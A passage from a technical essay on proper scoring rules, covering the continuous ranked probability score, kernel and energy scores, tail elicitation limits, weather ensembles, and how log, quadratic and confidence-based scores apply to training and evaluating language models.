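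The designer can repair this by giving nine o'clock a size of one in the reference measure. The forecaster then reports a probability for that moment and a density for all others. But a reference measure that gives every belief of this kind a density can assign positive size to only countably many points, so the designer has to know in advance where forecasters may want to put positive probability. Rounding causes the same problem. If the caretaker writes down whole minutes, a forecaster can put a narrow spike in her density at every whole minute and make her penalty as low as she likes. The organiser should then treat the answer as a count and ask for the probability of each minute.

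### The continuous ranked probability score

Instead of a density, the organiser can ask for the cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the reported probability that the lecture ends at most x minutes late. For every x there is a yes/no question, "at most x minutes late?", which he can grade with the quadratic score. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, integrates these penalties over all x:

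CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecaster gives probability ½ to the lecture ending on time and ½ to it ending 10 minutes late, and it ends 4 minutes late. F is ½ between 0 and 10, so the squared gap between F and 1{y ≤ x} is ¼ over those 10 minutes, and the penalty is 2.5. A forecaster who is certain of a single value gets a penalty equal to the distance between that value and the outcome, so a forecaster certain that the lecture would end on time would have received a penalty of 4.

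The score needs no density, so positive probability at nine o'clock causes no difficulty. It also takes account of distance, which the logarithmic score ignores. It has a second form,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the reported distribution. In the example, the draws are on average 5 minutes from the outcome and 5 minutes from each other, which gives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 again.

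We can show that the two forms agree by writing distances as integrals. The distance between two numbers a and b is the total length of the set of values x for which exactly one of them is at most x. For a random draw X and the outcome y, the probability that exactly one is at most x is F(x)(1 − F(x)) + (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})². For two independent draws X and X′, it is 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Integrating these probabilities over x gives E|X − y| and E|X − X′|. Subtracting half of the second from the first cancels the F(x)(1 − F(x)) terms and leaves the integral of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², which is the CRPS.

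The regret follows from the algebra for a single yes/no event. If the forecaster's belief has the cumulative distribution G, her expected penalty on the question for x is G(x)(1 − G(x)) + (F(x) − G(x))². Integrating gives

∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

Only the second integral, the regret, depends on how the report differs from the belief. Cumulative distribution functions are continuous from the right, so two that differ at some x also differ on a short interval just above it. Every dishonest report therefore has positive regret, and if the first integral is finite, only the honest report is optimal.

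For a normal belief, the expected penalty for an honest report is 0.564 times the standard deviation, so averages over different questions are misleading. If the organiser averages over lectures with a standard deviation of 1 minute and conferences with a standard deviation of an hour, the conferences determine almost all of the average. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version of the CRPS that corrects for this. It can be written as E|X − y|/D + ln D, where D is half the average distance between two draws from the report. Switching from minutes to seconds then only adds ln 60 to every penalty.

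### Beliefs without a finite mean

The first integral equals half the average distance between two independent draws from the belief, and it is finite exactly when the belief has a finite mean. The standard counterexample is the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). It looks like a normal distribution in the middle, but the probability of a value above a large x is still about 1/(πx). G(x)(1 − G(x)) shrinks at the same rate, so extending the range tenfold in both directions adds about 1.5 to the expected penalty for an honest report. That penalty is therefore infinite, and because no other report has a lower expected penalty, a forecaster with this belief expects an infinite penalty whatever she reports.

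The penalty is still finite at every outcome. For example, if the lecture ends exactly on time, a Cauchy report receives a CRPS of 0.44. The integral form gives this figure, but the distance form would subtract infinity from infinity.

A designer can cover some of these beliefs by replacing every distance in the second form with its square root. The score is then strictly proper for all beliefs under which the square root of |X| has a finite mean, including the Cauchy distribution. No positive power of the distance covers every belief, because when the tail probability shrinks like 1/ln x, every positive power of |X| has an infinite mean.

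A weight function removes the restriction completely. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, describe a weighted CRPS,

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

and call it proper for distributions with finite means. If w is positive everywhere and its total area is 1, the condition on the mean is unnecessary. The squared gap is never above 1, so the penalty lies between 0 and 1 and every expected penalty is finite. The regret is ∫ w(x)(F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is positive whenever F and G differ, by the same argument as before. The rule is therefore strictly proper for every countably additive belief about a real number.

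To avoid computing an integral, the organiser can again grade a single random question, this time with a threshold x drawn from the density w.

The drawback is that the total weight must be finite. Suppose w is the Cauchy density. A forecaster who is certain of 0 minutes when the answer is 1 gets a penalty of 0.25. One who is certain of 1,000 when the answer is 10,000 gets 0.0003, compared with 9,000 under the ordinary CRPS. Stretching w by a factor of 1,000 almost reverses the two penalties, to 0.0003 for the first error and 0.22 for the second. The designer has to choose which range of values to weight most heavily, because equal weights are as impossible here as on a countably infinite list of events.

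### Rare and extreme values

Even where the CRPS is strictly proper, it gives forecasters little incentive to report the probability of rare disasters accurately. Suppose a forecaster's belief about a delay is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 minute. She reports this distribution with weight 0.999 and puts the remaining 0.001 on a delay of 1,000 minutes, which raises the reported mean by about 1 minute. The two distribution functions differ by at most 0.001 over about 1,000 minutes, so the regret is about 0.001² × 1,000 = 0.001, compared with an expected penalty of 0.564 for an honest report.

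The table compares this with other errors. A normal distribution centred on 1,000 with standard deviation 1 replaces the single value 1,000 so that the logarithmic score can be included. This change leaves the CRPS figures the same. The second row uses the Cauchy density as the weight. The last column is for a forecaster who believes in the 0.1% chance but leaves it out of her report.

| Score | Report 1 minute too late throughout | Invent a 0.1% chance of about 1,000 minutes | Leave out a 0.1% chance of about 1,000 minutes |
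|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weighted CRPS | 0.06 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Logarithmic | 0.50 | 0.001 | 500 |

All three errors change the reported mean by 1 minute. The figure of 500 arises because the normal density at 1,000 is about e to the power −500,000, so one such delay incurs a penalty of about half a million. A report with heavier tails would incur a far smaller penalty. The logarithmic score penalizes leaving out a possible disaster, but it penalizes inventing one no more than the CRPS does.

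No proper scoring rule can fix this last weakness. Brehmer and Strokorb compare the tails of two distributions by the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding x. Two distributions with no upper limit are *tail equivalent* if this ratio approaches a positive, finite number as x grows. Suppose a forecaster's belief is G, and the class of beliefs includes some F with a heavier tail than G. Then, under any proper rule with finite expected penalties, there are reports whose tails are not equivalent to G's but whose regret is as close to 0 as one likes.

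The proof mixes the two distributions. Let the report M give weight λ to F and 1 − λ to G, and write S(M, G) for the expected penalty of reporting M when one believes G. The expected penalty of a fixed report is linear in the belief, so

(1 − λ) S(M, G) = S(M, M) − λ S(M, F).

Because the rule is proper, S(M, M) is at most S(G, M), and S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting these bounds and rearranging shows that the regret of reporting M under belief G is at most λ/(1 − λ) times the regret of reporting G under belief F. This bound goes to 0 as λ does, but M keeps the heavy tail of F however small λ is.

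The result depends partly on the tails, not only on the scores. With λ at 0.001, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 lectures would come from the heavy-tailed component, even if the mixture were true. In that case, no method that relies on those 100 outcomes could detect the component.

Asking about the tail directly also fails. Suppose the organiser asks for the latest time at which the lecture could end, and wants a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster gives her true answer. One forecaster's belief has an upper limit of 30 minutes and another's has an upper limit of 60. Any mixture of the two has a limit of 60, even if the second belief has a weight of one in a million. The expected penalty for answering 30 minus that for answering 60 changes linearly with this weight. The difference is negative at weight 0 and positive at weight 1, so it is zero at some weight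 in between. A forecaster whose belief is that mixture expects the same penalty for the right answer, 60, as for the wrong answer, 30. Brehmer and Strokorb extend this result to the usual indices of how fast a tail shrinks. They also show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of well-behaved supplementary questions solves the problem.

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users usually want something less extreme than the shape of the tail at infinity, such as a high quantile, and that scores can elicit this. The organiser could ask for the delay that the lecture has a 1% chance of exceeding, or for the probability of a delay above two hours.

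However, he should not wait for a long delay and then compare only that evening's forecasts. If forecasters know he will grade only evenings with delays above an hour, they do best to predict a long delay every time. In the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*, Ziegel (2025) warns against selecting cases by their outcomes for this reason, but adds that one can still check whether forecasts of extreme values are calibrated.

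### Several quantities at once

Suppose two speakers travel to the lecture on the same train. The train is equally likely to be on time or 10 minutes late, so both speakers are punctual or both are 10 minutes late. A forecaster who knows this could still report that their delays are independent, each with a 50% chance of being 10 minutes. If the organiser adds up a CRPS for each speaker, the forecaster gets the same total as for an honest report, whatever happens, because each speaker's own distribution is correct. Yet she has reported a 25% chance that both are late when she believes it is 50%. A sum of proper scores for single variables is proper for the joint distribution, but never strictly proper.

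The distance form of the CRPS extends easily to several quantities. If X, X′ and y are now lists of numbers and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the *energy score* is

E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β,

with β between 0 and 2. It is strictly proper for all beliefs under which ‖X‖^β has a finite mean, and with one quantity and β = 1 it is the CRPS. At β = 2 strict propriety fails, because the formula reduces to the squared distance between the reported mean and the outcome. In the train example with β = 1, an honest report has an expected penalty of 3.54 and the report of independent delays has 4.27, so the regret is 0.73.

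With many variables, energy scores respond weakly to errors in the correlations. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a remedy, the variogram score, which compares the reported and actual differences between pairs of variables. In the simplest version for the two speakers, the penalty is the squared gap between the actual difference in their delays and the mean difference implied by the report. The penalty is 0 for the honest report and 25 for the report of independent delays, which implies a mean difference of 5 minutes. The variogram score isn't strictly proper either, because certainty that both speakers are punctual and certainty that both are 10 minutes late imply the same difference. Adding a multiple of the energy score makes it strictly proper.

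Energy scores belong to the wider family of *kernel scores*, which replace the distance by another function h of two outcomes. For a belief with draws Y and Y′, the regret is

E h(X, Y) − ½ E h(X, X′) − ½ E h(Y, Y′),

and h is suitable if this is never negative. One choice is h(x, x′) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖²). It lies between 0 and 1, so all expected penalties are finite, and the score is strictly proper for every distribution, including those without a mean. But it treats all distant misses alike. If the answer is 10,000 minutes, certainty of 9,000 costs as much as certainty of 0.

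Kernel scores also apply to outcomes that aren't lists of numbers, such as positions on the globe. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, show that a compact space has a strictly proper kernel score with a continuous kernel exactly when it is *metrizable*, meaning that some measure of distance describes which outcomes are close together. Roughly, a space is compact if outcomes cannot run off to infinity or approach a point missing from the space. An hour that includes both its end points is compact, unlike the whole real line.

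The condition excludes the coughing records, which give a yes/no answer for every moment of an hour, if closeness means agreement at a finite list of moments. The space of records is then compact but not metrizable, so no continuous kernel works. If the records cover only a countable list of moments, the space is metrizable and a suitable kernel exists. This agrees with the counting argument for these records.

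Steinwart and Ziegel also find that strictly proper scores with bounded kernels can penalize very large errors only slightly. Whenever there are infinitely many outcomes to tell apart, some pairs of distributions have the maximum *total variation* distance, meaning that each gives probability 1 to an event to which the other gives probability 0, yet the regret of reporting one instead of the other is arbitrarily small. Similar pairs exist close to every distribution.

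For example, suppose the CRPS is used to score forecasts of when a lecture will end within a single hour. One forecaster believes that it will end on an even-numbered second, with all 1,800 equally likely, but she reports the odd-numbered seconds instead. Her regret, the increase in her expected penalty from misreporting, is about 0.00001 minutes, compared with an expected penalty of about 10 minutes for an honest report. The misreport would not matter to an organiser who wants to book a taxi.

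### Forecasting platforms and weather models

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score for questions with numerical answers. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it collects a probability density only inside a fixed range. If the answer falls inside the range, the score is the logarithm of the density at the answer. If the answer is above the upper bound, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes/no forecast of whether the answer would exceed the bound, using only the total probability the forecaster put above it.

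This amounts to a reference measure that equals length inside the range and assigns one unit in total to everything above it. A forecaster therefore has a reason to state the probability of exceeding the bound honestly, but can't express how far above it the answer might be and gains nothing from thinking about that. If the range for the lecture's delay stops at 60 minutes, delays of 61 and 1,000 minutes count as the same outcome.

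A designer who copies this method has to use the same multiplier on the logarithm inside and outside the range. Suppose the penalty is twice the negative logarithm of the reported probability for answers above the bound, but just the negative logarithm of the density for answers inside the range. A forecaster who thinks the answer has a 10% chance of exceeding the bound then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 18%.

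Metaculus also adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to each density and caps the height at about 35, on a scale where a flat forecast has a height of about 1. The cap stops forecasters from getting unlimited scores with narrow spikes. The layer prevents extreme penalties but, like the 1% mixture for counts, gives forecasters a reason to adjust their reports. The incentive is weak. For example, a forecaster who thinks the answer is three times as likely to fall in the lower half of the range as in the upper half, and has no other information, gains less than 0.0001 in logarithmic score by offsetting the layer.

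Meteorologists use the CRPS more than any other score for real-valued quantities, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Their forecasts are usually *ensembles*, sets of simulated futures that weather services produce by running a physical model several times with slightly different starting conditions. Ziegel notes that these ensembles are usually biased and too narrow. Both the CRPS and the energy score are easy to estimate from an ensemble, because the distance form needs only draws from the forecast and no density. This also makes them convenient for training neural networks that generate samples, including some language models.

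If a designer computes the average distance between ensemble members and includes each member's distance of 0 from itself, the estimate is too small and the score gives too little credit for spread. Suppose the truth follows a normal distribution, and the members are independent draws from a normal distribution with the right mean. With 2 members, the model scores best on average with only 38% of the true standard deviation. The figure is 83% with 10 members and 96% with 50. Waghmare and Ziegel give the unbiased estimate, which counts only pairs of different members.

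That estimate has its own flaw in small ensembles. If all members but one match the outcome exactly, the penalty is 0 no matter where the remaining member lies. The European weather centre ECMWF therefore trains its AI model AIFS-CRPS on an "almost fair" version of the CRPS, which removes most of the bias and avoids this problem.

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, which also underlies the company's WeatherNext 2, minimises the CRPS of each variable at each location separately. As the example of the two speakers shows, this objective doesn't penalise a model for getting the relations between places wrong. FGN's design makes it more likely to get them right. A single short list of random numbers drives each simulated future and affects every location, so the model has to produce the right spread everywhere with a few shared patterns. Because the training score doesn't measure whether the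 resulting weather maps are realistic, checking them requires a separate test of joint quantities, such as the average wind over a region.

The choice of score matters even when a model predicts only one variable. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) studies models that take a table of examples and predict a distribution for a missing entry. Standard benchmarks judge these models mainly by the error of a single predicted value. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes form two separate clusters and the mean lies between them, far from almost every observation, so even a perfect prediction of the mean may be useless. When the researchers fine-tuned two models, TabPFN and TabICL, on several proper scores, the choice of score changed the results, and training on a given score did not always give the best performance on that score. They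 suggest choosing the evaluation score to fit the decision being made and tuning the choice of training score like any other setting.

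## Scoring a language model's distribution over whole texts

The organiser would also like to know what the first question from the audience will be. Finite texts form a countable set, so the logarithmic score for whole-number outcomes applies to them too. No forecaster could list a probability for every possible question, but a language model can compute the probability of any given question because it builds texts piece by piece.

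### Next-token training as a logarithmic score

A language model treats a text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a *next-token probability* to each entry in the vocabulary and to a special marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens in turn and to the end marker.

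Suppose the model gives probability 0.2 to a question starting with "Who", 0.05 to "paid" coming next, 0.1 to a question mark after that, and 0.9 to the text then ending. The question "Who paid?" has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so its logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.0009 = 7.01. The penalties for the four steps are 1.61, 3.00, 2.30 and 0.11, which add up to the same number, apart from rounding. In general,

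−ln q(x₁…x_T) = −Σ ln q(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}),

where the last x is the end marker. Developers usually train language models by minimising the right-hand side, which they call the cross-entropy loss. Next-token training therefore applies the logarithmic score to whole texts.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) gives this identity and then divides the sum by the length of the text, to compare responses of different lengths. Used as a training penalty, the divided sum would reward inaccurate reports. If a one-token text and a ten-token text each have probability ½, reporting 0.91 for the short one and 0.09 for the long one gives the lowest expected penalty per token. Dividing a batch's total penalty by a fixed number of tokens does not change which report is best, because every text then gets the same weight.

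If the distribution that produced the training texts has finite entropy, strict propriety guarantees that it has a lower expected penalty than any other distribution. A finite average text length ensures finite entropy. For training to recover this distribution, the model must be able to represent it, and the developers need enough text and a training method that finds the minimum.

The score rewards a model for accurately forecasting what people write, whether or not it is true. It is used here for fitting rather than elicitation. Suppose that 90% of the texts that continue "The lecture starts at" give an out-of-date time, seven o'clock, and 10% give the correct time, eight. The best report is 0.9 for "seven" and 0.1 for "eight", with an expected penalty of 0.33. A model that gave "eight" a probability of 0.99 would be right about the lecture but have an expected penalty of 4.15.

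### Texts that never end

Next-token probabilities can add up to 1 at every step without the probabilities of all finite texts adding up to 1. Suppose the chance of stopping at step t, if the text has not stopped before, is 1/(t + 1)². The chance of stopping is ¼ at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The probability that the text is still going after n steps is

(1 − ¼)(1 − 1/9)…(1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2)/(2n + 2),

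which falls towards ½ and never goes below it. Half of the probability never reaches any finite text.

This resembles the fair lottery, where the tickets' probabilities add up to 0 although one ticket must win. Unlike the lottery, though, this case has further outcomes that account for the shortfall, namely the endless texts. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) adds them to the outcome space and proves that the next-token probabilities then determine exactly one countably additive distribution. In the example, that distribution gives the endless texts a total probability of ½. Each endless text may have probability 0, as a particular infinite sequence of coin flips does. This is consistent with countable additivity because there are uncountably many endless texts.

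Someone who insists that every text ends could keep the same next-token probabilities and spread the missing half of the probability over the finite texts, without adding to the probability of any single one. That belief would be finitely but not countably additive. It agrees with the countably additive belief on the probability that a text begins with any given sequence of tokens, so both get the same score if the score is computed from next-token probabilities. But a program that draws tokens with these probabilities runs forever half the time, and only the countably additive belief allows for that.

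Training only weakly discourages leakage. If all the training texts are finite, a model that leaks half its probability to infinite texts could double the probability of every finite text by eliminating the leak. This would lower its penalty by ln 2, about 0.69, per text, or about 0.0007 per token for a text of 1,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues call a model *tight* if it doesn't leak. They show that a model is tight if and only if its average chance of stopping at step t, among texts that have got that far, equals 1 at some step or has an infinite sum over all steps. A model with a stopping chance of 1/(t + 1) is therefore tight even though that chance approaches 0, because ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … is infinite. In one of their examples, a small recurrent network has a stopping chance of 1/(eᵗ + 1), which is always positive but shrinks so fast that finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.70.

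Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can't leak in this way if they have a fixed number of layers. Du and colleagues show that such a transformer's internal values stay bounded however long the text gets. The softmax, the usual formula for turning those values into probabilities, then keeps the chance of stopping above some positive minimum. The proof does not cover alternatives to the softmax that can assign a probability of 0.

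The method of choosing tokens can also make a tight model generate text forever. In another of their examples, after an "a" the model gives probability 0.7 to another "a", 0.2 to "b" and 0.1 to stopping. This model is tight, but a program that always picks the most probable token writes "a" forever.

A practical system with a length limit automatically meets the condition because its chance of stopping at the limit is 1, but this may not help much. If the chance of stopping is one in a million at each earlier step and the limit is 100,000 tokens, the program cuts off about 90% of its texts. A designer should then count "cut off after these tokens" as a different outcome from a text that ends there on its own.

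### Quadratic and spherical scores, token by token

Unlike the logarithmic score, the quadratic and spherical scores need Σ q(x)², a sum over all possible texts. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that there are about Vᵀ texts for a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of T. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maximum length of 500, that is roughly 10²²⁵³ texts.

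The sum equals the chance that two texts drawn independently from the model are identical, so one can estimate it by sampling pairs of texts. With long texts, almost every pair differs, so the estimate is almost always 0.

Even an exact value would help little in training, because both scores barely penalize misplaced probability when there are very many outcomes, as with counts. If a text has 20 tokens with ten equally likely choices at each step, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 10²⁰ wrong texts has a spherical regret of only 10⁻¹⁰ and a far smaller quadratic regret.

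Shao and colleagues therefore apply the scores to one token at a time and add up the results. The quadratic version has the penalty

Σ_t [1 − 2q(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}) + Σ_v q(v | x₁…x_{t−1})²],

where v runs over the vocabulary. Each step is a forecast with a finite list of outcomes, so its regret is zero only if the reported next-token probabilities are correct. Since the next-token probabilities determine the probability of every text, the sum is strictly proper for whole texts as well, as long as their average length is finite.

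Summing quadratic scores over tokens gives a different rule from applying the quadratic score to whole texts, and it lacks two useful features of the logarithmic score. First, the token-level score depends on how the text is split into tokens. If a word consists of two tokens, each with two equally likely options, its penalty is ½ + ½ = 1. If the word is a single token with four equally likely options, its penalty is 0.75. The logarithmic penalty is ln 4 either way. Second, the token-level penalty can be small even when a model rules out what actually happened. One token with probability 0 makes the whole text impossible under the model, but it adds at most 2 to a sum that may have a thousand terms.

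Shao and colleagues encountered these mild penalties when they tried to train models to keep a little probability on every option. Their example has 100 options, with a target probability of 0.901 for one and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that assigns 1 to the favourite and 0 to the rest has a regret of about 0.01 under the quadratic score and 0.00005 under the spherical score, but infinite regret under the logarithmic score. They fixed the problem by adding a logarithmic term for any option whose probability falls below the target minimum.

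In Shao and colleagues' experiments on translation and summarization, models trained from scratch learned fastest and performed best with the logarithmic score, followed by the spherical score and then the quadratic score. They suggest that the logarithmic score gives a stronger training signal early on, and that the training settings, which they took from earlier work, suit it better. The first explanation can be checked by considering an untrained model, which gives each of 32,000 tokens about the same probability. Raising the correct token's raw score slightly then reduces the logarithmic penalty about 16,000 times as much as the quadratic one, although common training methods partly compensate for such differences in scale.

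The other scores did better when the researchers used them to continue training models already trained with the logarithmic score. Translations improved slightly. On English to German, for example, the quadratic score raised BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.6 to 28.0. The gains were larger when the researchers used these scores to teach the language model LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. Its average BLEU over four translation tasks was 20.9 with the quadratic score and 17.6 with the logarithmic one. For LLaMA-13B the gain was about half as large.

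These results are weak evidence about whether the models' probabilities are honest. BLEU grades a single output, which the researchers found by searching for a highly probable text, and a model can produce better single outputs while its probabilities for everything else get worse. In the English–German experiment, the models' logarithmic scores worsened markedly while their quadratic scores, spherical scores and BLEU improved. The logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores have the same optimum, but training a model that can't reach it involves trade-offs between them. Researchers still use token-level alternatives. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes training with a family of power scores that includes the quadratic one.

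### Predicting vectors instead of tokens

A model that writes one token at a time has to run once for every token. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, try to save computation by predicting several tokens at once. In their design, CALM, an *autoencoder* compresses each group of four tokens into a vector, a list of 128 numbers, and can recover over 99.9% of the tokens from it. A Transformer reads the text so far and passes its result to a small network, which combines it with random numbers and outputs one possible next vector. The autoencoder then turns this vector into four tokens.

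The number of possible vectors is infinite, and the network produces samples without giving their density, so the developers can't compute a logarithmic score. They train with the energy score instead, which needs only distances between samples. At each step they draw 8 vectors from the model and 100 from a narrow distribution around the correct vector, since the autoencoder deliberately adds noise. When they compare model samples with each other, they never compare a sample with itself, which avoids the bias towards narrow forecasts that affects small weather ensembles.

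The noise is needed because the energy score measures distance between vectors, not texts. A vector of only 10 numbers was enough to recover the four tokens, but the space was so tightly packed that a tiny error could make a vector decode to unrelated words. The energy score is still strictly proper in that space, since a perfect model makes no errors. But for an imperfect model, a small regret is useful only if nearby vectors decode to the same tokens.

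The energy score also depends on the autoencoder, so it can't be used to compare CALM with other models. Shao and colleagues introduce BrierLM for that purpose, a reward based on the quadratic score. It takes two samples from the model, adds 1 for each that matches the actual text, and subtracts 1 if they match each other. The expected result is 2q(y) − Σ q(x)², where y is the actual text, which equals 1 minus the quadratic penalty. They average this over many positions, separately for passages of one, two, three and four tokens, with the model given the correct preceding text. BrierLM is 100 times the geometric mean of the four averages. Matches are common enough in such short passages for the estimate to work.

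The table gives their main results. Compute is in units of 10²⁰ operations for training and 10⁸ operations per token for use.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Compute in use | BrierLM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Transformer-M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
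| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM-M nearly matches the smallest standard model with 44% less training compute and 34% less compute to run. The largest CALM model, CALM-XL, loses the training advantage: judging by the two larger Transformers, a standard model with the same BrierLM of 8.53 would need about as much compute to train, though over a third more to run. The savings come from grouping tokens, not from the energy score. CALM needed more compute than a standard model and performed worse when each vector held one token, and its performance dropped again at eight tokens per vector.

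Shao and colleagues support BrierLM by showing that it agrees closely with the logarithmic penalty, with a correlation of −0.966 over the training of their standard models. They could not check this for CALM, which has no logarithmic score, and the two measures might disagree there. If a model never produces some rare but correct continuation, BrierLM hardly changes, while a logarithmic penalty would be infinite.

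Work in 2026 has adopted vector prediction more than the energy score. *AudioCALM* (2026) applies the design to sound but trains with flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into data in small steps. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) also predicts vectors for text, and chooses tokens at the end by projecting each vector onto the vocabulary. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested how well simple substitutes reproduce the decoders of several such models. For CALM, the results differed greatly between vectors made from real text and vectors the model had generated. This was a side experiment with a limited fitting budget, but it suggests that a decoder's accuracy on real text poorly predicts what happens when the model generates text.

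Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, return to the token-level quadratic score. The models they study turn token probabilities into a vector by averaging the tokens' vectors, weighted by probability. If four tokens' vectors sit at the corners of a square, an even split between either pair of opposite corners gives the centre of the square. A quadratic penalty on the token probabilities can distinguish these two forecasts, which have no token in common, but a penalty on the distance between the average and the correct vector can't. Models trained further with the quadratic penalty produced more predictable text, as measured by a separate language model, than models trained with the distance penalty or the logarithmic score. That measure isn't a proper score, because a model can also make its text more predictable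 by making it less varied.

Kernel scores are another option when a model provides only samples. *Open CDLM* (2026) represents each text with numbers derived from the internal states of an older language model, GPT-2-large, as it processes the text, and uses a kernel distance to compare generated texts with real ones. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of distance for training. Such a comparison is strict only if the numbers capture every difference between two distributions of texts, and the second paper acknowledges that its theory does not establish this.

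### The probability of a wording and of a claim

Suppose a model is asked who paid for a speaker's study, and the correct answer is the city council. The model gives probability 0.2 to each of the answers "The city council", "The council paid for it" and "It was council money", 0.3 to "A drug company", and a total of 0.1 to all other answers. Its most probable wording is wrong, but it gives the correct claim a total probability of 0.6.

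If the speaker replies "The city council", the model's logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. By the chain rule, 0.51 of this is for the claim, −ln 0.6, and the other 1.10 is for uncertainty about which of three phrasings the speaker would choose. A second model gives 0.35 to "The city council", 0.05 to the other two correct phrasings together, and 0.6 to the drug company. Its penalty for the wording is lower, at 1.05, although it gives the correct claim a probability of only 0.4. Next-token training therefore favours the second model here, even though someone who wants to know who paid should prefer the first.

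A model that matched the distribution of texts perfectly would also give the right probability that each claim is made, which is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. For imperfect models, accuracy about wordings and accuracy about claims can differ. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that models trained only to predict text typically have well-calibrated next-token probabilities. This is direct evidence about their answers when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, but not when it is a sentence. Most models that people use have also had further training, after which token probabilities may be unreliable guides to whether an answer is correct, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns. Adding up the probabilities of phrasings such as "The city council", "The council paid for it" and "It was council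 money" gives the probability that the model will name the council, which is separate from the probability that the council paid, and the model has not yet reported the second.

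## Turning an open-ended question into a report that can be scored

A forecaster can't write out a probability for every answer to an open-ended question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is just as impractical for a language model that reasons at length before each answer. The organiser therefore has to ask for a smaller report and choose a scoring rule that suits it.

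On the earlier question of who paid for the speaker's study, the forecaster has the same probabilities as the first language model: 0.6 for the city council, 0.3 for a drug company and 0.1 for everyone else.

### One answer and a confidence

In an *answer-plus-confidence report*, she names one answer and states a probability q that it is correct. Damani and colleagues reward such reports with 1 if the answer is correct, minus the Brier penalty on the confidence. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p, the expected reward is

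p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)².

If she reports her confidence honestly, her expected score is p², and any other confidence gives a lower one. Since p² grows with p, she should name the answer she thinks most probable. Naming the council gives her an expected score of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for the drug company.

The organiser learns her most probable answer and its probability, but not how she divides the other 0.4. Someone who assigns all of it to the drug company would submit the same report as someone who spreads it over hundreds of possible donors.

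The bonus for a correct answer has to be large enough that a plausible answer scores better than one that is certainly wrong. Under the Brier penalty alone, naming the council earns −0.24 in expectation, while naming a walrus with confidence 0 earns 0. A bonus of ½ makes the expected reward p² − p/2, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is still negative for every answer with a probability between 0 and ½.

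With the logarithmic penalty, even a bonus of 1 is too small. The expected score of an honest report is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Probability of the named answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1, Brier penalty | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Bonus of 1, logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

An open-ended question always has an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as the walrus. Under the logarithmic penalty, the forecaster should give that answer unless her best answer has a probability of at least about 0.65. If the organiser supplies the answer and asks only how likely it is, she can't choose one that is certain to be wrong, and the logarithmic penalty works well.

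Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let the reward be λ for a correct answer, minus a proper penalty S(q, c), where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A more probable answer always earns at least as much as a less probable one exactly when

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

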